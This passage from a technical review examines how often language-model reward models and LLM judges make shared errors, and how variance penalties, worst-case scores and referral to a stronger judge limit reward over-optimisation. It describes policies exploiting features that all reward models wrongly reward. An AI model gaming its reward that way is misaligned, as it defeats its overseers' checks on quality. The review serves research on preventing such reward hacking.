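The researchers also compared six ways of combining the five scores. When each rule chose from 32 answers, these were the results on 120 test problems:

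| Rule | Selected answers that were correct |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| CARE, which models hidden factors common to the judges | 9.2% |
| Plain mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum score | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to minimise the error variance | 10.8% |

The difference between 10.0% and 10.8% is one problem, and no rule was reliably better than the plain mean. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so every rule failed on most of the problems where it could have picked a correct one.

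Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for real data. Their certificate estimates the variance of the error from pairs of answers, adds an allowance for sampling error, and uses the result to calculate a limit on how far the selected score can overstate quality. With 80 pairs, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance was about 0.61. The limit was valid, but in all 855 settings it was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores. Because the allowance shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, reducing it to about 0.017 would take around 100,000 pairs.

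The comparison of rules covers one task and one small policy, which has 360 million parameters and solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt. A stronger policy would make different mistakes, which might be harder for the reward models to detect.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models that answer questions or judge responses provide broader evidence on shared errors. Developers often build reward models from these models or use them as references, though most of them do not output a single reward.

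*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture.

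Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. They also found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). A judge from outside the ensemble may therefore not be an independent reference.

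In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine language models from seven families on 1,000 response pairs from RewardBench. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.44, which gives the panel an effective size of 1.99 independent votes. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and the 99.5% expected if the nine votes were independent. Weighting the judges by accuracy did not improve on the majority vote.

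On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine judges agreed. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The reference answers were the majority views of 100 people, who disagreed on many items, so some of these errors may reflect ambiguity. Even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, though, the panel's effective size was only 2.67.

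Judges with very different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models that write out a verdict with Jev, a classifier-like model that only assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of this agreement may come from the human labels. Jev and the language models rated most kinds of text lower than people did, which could happen if the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

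*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three developers. A noisy reference probably affects this figure too. Every forecast is compared with the same outcome, so an event that nobody could have predicted adds to every model's error. Even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors for this reason, although the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

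Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter of them, so the errors of every pair have zero correlation. If all three models are independent, they are all wrong on 12.5% of questions. If the number of wrong models is always one or three, they are all wrong on 25%, and if it is always zero or two, they are never all wrong.

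Chen (2026) proves this in general in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* and measures the effect for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The count is small, and any mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. Still, the result suggests that an effective size calculated from average correlations can understate the risk of a unanimous error.

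### Whether different origins make errors more independent

Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors, but usually not by much. In the table, *Hidden Clones* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images, and the figures from Gorbett and colleagues are for linear probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations.

| Study | Models | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
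|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 15 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 15 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A lower correlation also does less to prevent joint errors than one might expect. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

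p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate at which both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found an even smaller benefit from mixing model families, with joint error rates of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the joint error rate was slightly higher across families.

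Probes resemble reward heads, since both compute a judgement from a model's internal features. In the same study, probes were wrong together less often than the models' written answers were, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. Knowing which family a model belongs to is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how similar the errors are. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separate pretraining runs made reward models more useful as an ensemble, but all their models had the same architecture and similar pretraining data, so there may have been more shared error for separate pretraining to remove.

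Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to use models' outputs to measure the relevant differences between them. They compressed pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from each model. If two responses compress much better together than separately, they share structure. The researchers then removed the part of the result predictable from the same responses with their characters shuffled, so that length and character frequencies would not dominate.

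One study compared the structure of 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, then checked how often the models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average rank correlation between structural difference and shared errors was modest, at −0.22, and weakened to −0.11 with a better measure of meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after controlling for structure.

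Majority votes among five models chosen by this measure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. The method needs no labels, so a developer could use it to choose base models for an ensemble before training any reward models. Nobody has yet shown that the benefit persists when all the members learn from the same preference pairs.

Another approach is to look for shared errors in the models' activations. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of two models to find false claims that both models' probes had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on claims from its training dataset but only 0.64 to 0.66 under distribution shift, when it was tested on new datasets. A classifier that used one model's activations worked just as well, and an ordinary probe trained to recognise true claims did better, with an AUROC of 0.90 on claims from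 its training dataset. All these classifiers learned from labelled claims, so they too relied on an outside reference.

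## Using variance to penalise, select or refer responses

A developer who has a variance for every score can lower the uncertain scores, limit how far the policy moves towards uncertain responses, or send uncertain cases to a better judge. None of these corrects an error that all the ensemble members share.

### Penalties and worst-case scores

The most common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean score:

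penalised reward = m − λs²

Here m is the mean of the members' scores, s² is their variance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The rule assumes that overrated responses have higher variances than accurately scored ones. Some developers subtract k standard deviations instead. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest of the members' scores as the reward and assumes that at least one member does not overrate the response.

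Suppose five members score response A at 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, and all of them score response B at 4. A's mean is 6.8 and its variance is 7.2. The last column shows what happens if the fifth member also gives A an undeserved 8:

| Rule | A | B | A, if all five members give 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.8 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 4.1 | 4 | 8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.2 | 4 | 8 |
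| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The variance penalty and the lowest score both select B. That choice is right if the fifth member detected a flaw in A that the others missed. If the fifth member is wrong, both rules reject A even though it is twice as good as B. When all five members overrate A by the same amount, the penalty is zero and every rule selects A.

Small differences in the formula can change the outcome. Coste and colleagues calculate the variance by dividing by K instead of K − 1, which lowers the variance to 5.76 and raises A's penalised reward to 3.92, only just below B's. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score doubled, the developer would have to halve λ to get the same choices. A penalty that is a multiple of the standard deviation needs no such adjustment.

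The variance penalty can also lower a response's reward when a member raises its score. If all five members give a response 8 and one then raises its score to 14, the mean rises to 9.2, but the variance goes from 0 to 7.2. With λ = 0.5, the penalised reward falls from 8 to 5.6, even though the lowest score is still 8.

Taking the ensemble's lowest score avoids tuning λ, but adding members to improve the estimate also makes the rule more pessimistic. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of twenty is 1.87 below it.

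### Deriving the penalty from the KL strength

Most developers choose λ by trial and error. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived a value from β, the strength of the KL penalty. They start with a distribution p over the rewards that a response might deserve, such as the scores of an ensemble. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a more pessimistic distribution Q, but has to pay for the change:

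effective reward = the minimum over Q of [average reward under Q + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward r by e^(−r/β) and rescales, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting this Q into the expression gives

effective reward = −β ln(average of e^(−r/β) under p)

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β leaves

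effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the usual variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The general formula also approaches two of the other rules, the mean when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to zero.

The normal version and the exact formula can give very different answers for response A:

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Mean minus λ times the variance | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 6.08 | 6.09 |
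| 1 | 0.5 | 3.20 | 3.60 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −7.60 | 2.40 |

At β = 0.25, the normal version gives A a reward of −7.6, although no member scored it below 2. A normal distribution with variance 7.2 includes very low rewards, and a small β lets the adversary put most of the weight on them. The exact formula uses only the five scores, so its result cannot go below 2.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal version as the default for small ensembles, because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. The exact formula also tends to give too high a value in a small sample, which will often miss the lowest plausible rewards. But in their example, an ensemble of ten in which two members disagree with the rest, the normal version falls below every score when β is small. A developer could calculate both and distrust the normal version whenever it falls below the lowest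 score.

The derivation depends on two choices. The first is to use the same β for the policy's KL penalty and the adversary's cost, which Hahami and colleagues do for simplicity. If the adversary's cost were cβ, λ would be 1/(2cβ). The second, more important choice is to assume an adversary at all. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper averages over the uncertain reward instead and arrives at μ + σ²/(2β), a bonus for uncertainty. A developer who has already decided to be pessimistic can therefore use the adversarial derivation to set the size of the penalty, but it does not show that pessimism is right.

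The derived λ is also correct only if the variance estimate is. If an ensemble's variance is a quarter of the true value on every response, the penalty is also a quarter of what it should be, and the developer can fix this by using 2/β instead of 1/(2β). But if the variance is correct on familiar responses and a quarter of the true value on unfamiliar ones, no single λ is right for both. The value that suits the unfamiliar responses would penalise familiar ones four times too heavily.

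Random error in the variance matters more when λ is large. With five ensemble members and normally distributed scores, the variance estimate has a relative error of 71%, so a penalty of 14.4 would typically be wrong by about 10 points, which is more than the gap between most responses.

Developers have used much weaker penalties. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in a reinforcement learning run with β = 0.01, for which the derivation gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for miscalibrated variance. But a factor of 500 is large for miscalibration to explain, and it may instead mean that the adversary is far too strong when β is small. Hahami and colleagues did not test the derived penalty on a language model.

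### Tests against a synthetic truth

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules for training language models in 2023. As the oracle, or "gold" model, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, which labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained a finetune ensemble of five much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, on these labels. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

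The researchers first tested best-of-n, with up to 12,500 responses to each prompt from a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. With accurate labels, selecting by the mean, by the lowest score or with a variance penalty each improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, so averaging alone accounts for much of this gain. With noisy labels, the improvement reached about 75%, and as n grew, the gold score eventually fell when they selected by the mean, but not when they used the lowest score or a penalty of half the variance. This difference is more informative than the percentages, because a reward has no natural zero.

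In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.01) stopped it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required β = 0.2, and the final policy was significantly worse. The exact value of λ made little difference within a reasonable range, and ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well.

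These results come from small models, although the advantage over a single reward model persisted when the ensemble's members had 1.3 billion parameters. The larger limitation is that the experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so it cannot reveal errors that the ensemble shares with the gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained ensembles on human preferences and found that policies could still exploit features that all the members rewarded.

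In 2024, Yang and colleagues used nearly the same best-of-n design to test a Bayesian reward model. Its variance, Λ, came from the Laplace approximation on the LoRA adapters of a model with 70 million parameters, so the penalty did not require an ensemble. They compared two penalised rewards:

r − kΛ and r − k√Λ

Without a penalty, the gold score started to fall at large n. Both penalties helped considerably and about equally, though the variance penalty may have done slightly better at smaller n. The penalties on the selected responses also grew with n, which suggests that the responses chosen under harder selection were more uncertain. An ordinary ensemble did much better than a single unpenalised reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble helped further.

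Yang and colleagues show these results as curves for several values of k. Someone without a gold model could not use such curves to find the best k and would need human ratings or another outside reference to choose it. In their conclusion, they claim a similar benefit in reinforcement learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

### Penalising the average response

Penalising each response separately treats every response as overrated, even when they could not all be overrated at once. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) addresses this with AdvPO, which trains the policy against whichever plausible setting of the reward head's weights gives the policy's responses the lowest average reward.

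For a single response with embedding e, the paper's uncertainty is b√(eᵀM⁻¹e). The matrix M summarises the training embeddings, and b sets how wide a range of weights counts as plausible. AdvPO applies the same formula to an average:

objective = average reward gain − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The vector g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as good answers from the dataset. The reward gain is also measured relative to these references, so the penalty does not discourage the policy from producing responses more like them.

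Suppose the preference data contain no information about verse, and the policy writes two responses whose verse features are +1 and −1 relative to the references. A penalty on each response would lower both rewards. But the head has only one weight for verse, so if that weight is too high, one reward is too high and the other is too low by the same amount. Their average is correct, and AdvPO applies no penalty. This reasoning requires the reward to be linear, or nearly linear, in the embedding.

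The researchers trained reward models and policies with 7 billion parameters on human preferences. GPT-4 and human labellers then compared the policies' responses. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the method named first:

| Comparison | Assistant answers | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs no penalty | 6.5 | 20 |
| AdvPO vs no penalty | 11 | 57 |
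| AdvPO vs no penalty, both with reference responses | 10 | 16 |
| AdvPO vs penalty on each response | 11.5 | 37 |
| AdvPO with vs without reference responses | 6 | 57 |

On the summaries, AdvPO's lead of 57 points shrinks to 16 when the unpenalised method also uses reference responses, so most of the lead comes from the references rather than the uncertainty. Subtracting a reference score removes the arbitrary offset between prompts, which may make training easier with or without a penalty. On the assistant answers, where the references were of mixed quality, the lead hardly changes. The first row is a simpler test of a penalty, because neither method uses references. There, the penalty improves results on both tasks, using uncertainty from one reward model instead of an ensemble.

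The paper also includes a synthetic test with a gold model of 13 billion parameters. The gold score declined under ordinary training but not under AdvPO. However, the AdvPO policy stayed much closer to its starting point, which may explain part of the benefit.

### Limiting movement in uncertain directions

Instead of changing the reward, a developer can make it more expensive for the policy to move towards uncertain responses. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) maximises the average reward subject to the constraint

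average of σ²(x, y) × ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] ≤ ε

Here π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy, σ² is the variance of the reward, and the average is over the new policy's responses. Without σ², this would be an ordinary limit on the KL divergence. Weighting by σ² means that doubling the probability of a response adds 0.07 to its term if its variance is 0.1, but 5.0 if its variance is 7.2. Unlike a KL divergence, the total can be negative, because making uncertain responses less likely adds large negative terms. These allow the policy to change more on other responses while staying within the limit.

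For a simpler version that measures movement by squared distance, the paper proves that weighting the movement by variance never increases the chance that the new policy is worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that each estimated reward equals the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with a known variance. In the proof, the chance of ending up with a worse policy depends on the direction of the movement and not on its size, so the benefit does not come from moving less. In a simulation with three possible responses, the policy ended up worse than it started 39% of the time without the weighting and 0.15% of the time with it.

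Errors in real reward models are not independent in this way. A model that overrates one padded answer will usually overrate others, and the guarantee does not cover a policy that moves towards all of them together.

The researchers trained 80 policies with each method. For GPT-2, a small language model, ten reward models supplied the mean and variance, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The weighting made the outcome more reliable but did not significantly change the average true reward, which was 0.31 without it and 0.34 with it. The variance of the results between policies fell from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share of policies that did worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

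In six further experiments, the variance instead represented disagreement between raters. The researchers asked a language model for a range of scores that would cover people's opinions of a text's aesthetic value. They drew the training reward at random from this range and treated the midpoint as the truth, so the variance was correct by design. With the weighting, the variance between policies was 2.5 to 9 times smaller, again with no significant change in the average.

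The published algorithm allows another explanation for the variance-aware policy's advantage. The ordinary version subtracts ln(π/π₀) from the reward, while the variance-aware version subtracts σ² times as much. For a range 20 points wide, σ² is 33, so the variance-aware policy is penalised 33 times as heavily for the same movement. Policies that barely move will also produce more consistent results. When the researchers narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10, the advantage shrank, with the ratio of the two variances falling from 4.5 to 1.8. They attribute this to smaller differences in variance between responses, but the overall penalty for moving fell too. An ordinary KL penalty with the same average strength would be a fairer comparison.

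### Pessimistic selection in 2026

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), a more recent best-of-n study, replaces variance with a direct measure of unfamiliarity. It adapts an idea from research on exploration, in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching situations that a predictor handles badly, by turning the bonus into a penalty.

They take the features from a hidden layer of the reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict them from the prompt and response. The smaller network learns from ordinary responses by the policy, without any preference labels. Its predictions should be good for similar responses and poor for unusual ones. The unfamiliarity of a response is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, and the selection rule is to choose the response with the highest value of

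r − λ × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

after putting the reward and the unfamiliarity on the same scale. Nothing in this formula compares reward models, so the penalty is not a predictive variance. It assumes that the reward is less reliable on unusual responses, whether or not other reward models would disagree about them.

The policy was a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, and correct answers to the problems provided the truth. The smaller network trained only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then tested the rules on GSM8K, on the harder problems in MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the response chosen from 512, with the best accuracy at any n in brackets:

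| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Reward and unfamiliarity | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |
| Unfamiliarity only | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised the final accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and prevented most of the decline from the peak. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward worked better than combining it with the penalty. The reward model had become unreliable there, especially on BigBench-Hard, where selecting by reward alone found a correct answer only 1.7% of the time. A penalty can reduce the influence of such a reward model, but it cannot provide the missing information about which answers are correct.

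Final accuracy on GSM8K was higher when the small network predicted the reward model's features (81.0%) than when it predicted those of a random network (at most 74.9% with any mixture of the two scores). The most accurate predictors led to final accuracies of 78.4% and 80.2%, while simpler ones reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also predicts the features of unusual responses well, so it no longer flags them. A developer would therefore have to tune how limited the predictor is.

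Some of the benefit may come from penalising unfamiliar formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the combined rule moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the solution looked unfamiliar because it did not present the final answer in the required form. The penalty correctly lowered the solution's rank, but probably not because of the mistake in its reasoning.

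This study has a better reference than those from 2023 and 2024, since whether an answer is correct does not depend on a gold model's scores. It also covers prompts outside the penalty's training data. But it tests unfamiliarity on problems with short, checkable answers, so the older studies remain more direct evidence about variance.

### What a penalty costs

A penalty also suppresses good responses just because they are new. Suppose a policy finds a better way to organise an explanation, and five reward models score it at 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The mean score matches the true quality of 8, but the variance is 2.5. With λ = 2, the penalised reward is 3, so the new response ranks below a familiar one that all five models score at 4. With λ = 0.5, the penalised reward is 6.75, and the new response ranks higher.

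This problem can persist because if the policy stops writing such explanations, raters never see them, and the reward models get no data that would reduce the variance. Active learning does the opposite and collects labels where the variance is high. Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty beats ordinary best-of-n in a simplified setting where the true reward does not depend on the unfamiliar features. Avoiding those features does no harm in that setting, but a real policy may need them to improve.

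Since the KL penalty already discourages all new responses, a variance penalty is worth adding only if it distinguishes good new responses from bad ones. A policy that looks safer under a variance penalty may only have moved less from the reference policy, so policies should be compared at the same KL divergence.

Best-of-n makes this comparison easy. If no two responses have the same score, the KL divergence between the selected responses and the starting policy is

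ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy depends on n but not on the rule that ranks the responses. At n = 512 it is 5.2, whether the developer selects by the mean, the lowest score or a penalised reward. Any difference between two rules at the same n must therefore come from which responses they choose. In the experiment by Coste and colleagues with noisy labels, selecting by the mean led to a decline that the variance penalty avoided. This is good evidence that penalising variance can do more than keep the policy close to the original, at least with small models and a synthetic ground truth. The GSM8K result shows the same for unfamiliarity.

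The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model, a KL penalty 20 times as strong stopped over-optimisation but significantly reduced quality. An ensemble with a variance penalty did better, which suggests that the variance penalty does more than slow the policy down, but averaging across the ensemble explains part of the difference. With noisy labels, the ensemble's plain mean gave its best final result at β = 0.1, while the variance penalty gave its best at β = 0.01. This suggests that the variance penalty reduced the need for a KL penalty more than averaging alone did.

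A developer can also check the penalty directly by taking a sample of prompts, finding the cases where the penalty changed which response ranked first, and asking a human rater to compare the old and new top responses. If the rater prefers the new one only about half the time, the penalty is making selection more cautious without helping to identify better responses.

### Referring uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

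Referral avoids some of this cost, because a high uncertainty leads to a second opinion instead of a lower score. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it with their SNGP reward model, which gives an uncertainty u for each pair of responses. They set a threshold and applied this rule:

- If u is at or below the threshold, use the reward model's predicted difference in reward.
- If u is above it, ask DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, which response is better.

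The rule treats the judge's preference for one response as near-certain and a tie as a difference of zero. The method assumes that u identifies pairs on which the judge is more likely to be right than the reward model. A stronger judge cannot remove disagreement between raters, so such disagreement should not trigger a referral. Xu and colleagues therefore use u rather than how close the predicted probability is to 50%.

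They trained the reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, on 6,766 pairs and tested it on two benchmarks. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs. RM-Bench has 11,943 and includes many in which the worse response has the more attractive style. For comparison, they referred the same number of pairs at random. Without any referral, accuracy was 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. The last two columns give the gain over these figures, in percentage points per 100 calls to the judge:

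| Benchmark | Pairs referred | Accuracy, uncertain pairs referred | Accuracy, random pairs referred | Gain per 100 calls, uncertain | Gain per 100 calls, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 58 (1.9%) | 88.0% | 87.2% | 1.21 | −0.17 |
| RewardBench | 274 (9.2%) | 89.2% | 87.5% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| RewardBench | 719 (24.1%) | 90.6% | 88.2% | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| RewardBench | 1,270 (42.5%) | 91.6% | 89.1% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
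| RM-Bench | 242 (2.0%) | 68.7% | 68.5% | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| RM-Bench | 1,285 (10.7%) | 71.6% | 70.0% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| RM-Bench | 3,188 (26.7%) | 76.6% | 73.5% | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| RM-Bench | 5,270 (44.1%) | 81.9% | 77.1% | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Referring every pair would give an accuracy of 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. The gains per call are not comparable between the benchmarks, because one call covers a larger share of the smaller benchmark. The accuracies are also averages over categories, so they do not convert directly into a number of corrected pairs.

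On RewardBench, referring pairs by uncertainty gained at least twice as much per call as referring them at random. The gain per call was largest for the most uncertain pairs and fell as the threshold dropped. On RM-Bench, the gain was closer to 1.5 times that of random referral, and referring the most uncertain pairs helped hardly more than referring the rest. The reward model made so many mistakes there that even random referral corrected many of them.

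The combination can be more accurate than either model alone. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the reward model was right 95.8% of the time and the judge 95.5%. Referring the most uncertain 42.5% of all the benchmark's pairs to the judge raised accuracy on the chat questions to 98.3%, which was possible only because the two models made different mistakes.

Comparing the methods by number of judge calls slightly overstates the benefit of referring pairs by uncertainty, because the judge took longer over uncertain pairs. On RewardBench, referral by uncertainty was still more accurate than random referral for about the same judging time. Referring 24.1% of the pairs by uncertainty took 540 seconds and gave an accuracy of 90.6%, while referring 42.5% at random took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, referring 26.7% by uncertainty took 2,200 seconds. Interpolating between the random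 results suggests that random referral would have reached about 74.8% in that time, which makes the lead about 1.9 points for equal time, compared with 3.1 for equal calls.

The study does not compare u with a simpler signal that any reward model provides, the size of the predicted difference. Referring the pairs with the smallest differences might work equally well. The results therefore show that u is better than chance, but not that a developer needs an uncertainty method to decide which pairs to refer.

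Xu and colleagues also used referral during reinforcement learning, where the policy wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the differences between them. They measured the trained policies' win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions:

| Share of pairs referred | Uncertain pairs referred | Random pairs referred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 28.1% |
| About 6.5% | 28.9% | 26.5% |
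| About 9% | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| About 18% | 29.8% | 28.5% |

Uncertainty-based referral did better than random referral at every threshold, but it raised the win rate by only 0.8 to 1.7 points over no referral. Random referral lowered the win rate by 1.6 points at the lowest referral rate, even though the judge is more accurate than the reward model. This drop may be noise between training runs, in which case the gains could be noise too. It may also come from mixing two kinds of reward, since a near-certain verdict from the judge can outweigh several moderate differences from the reward model. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the policy trained without referral averaged 7.65, and the policies trained with uncertainty-based referral averaged between 7.63 and 7.71.
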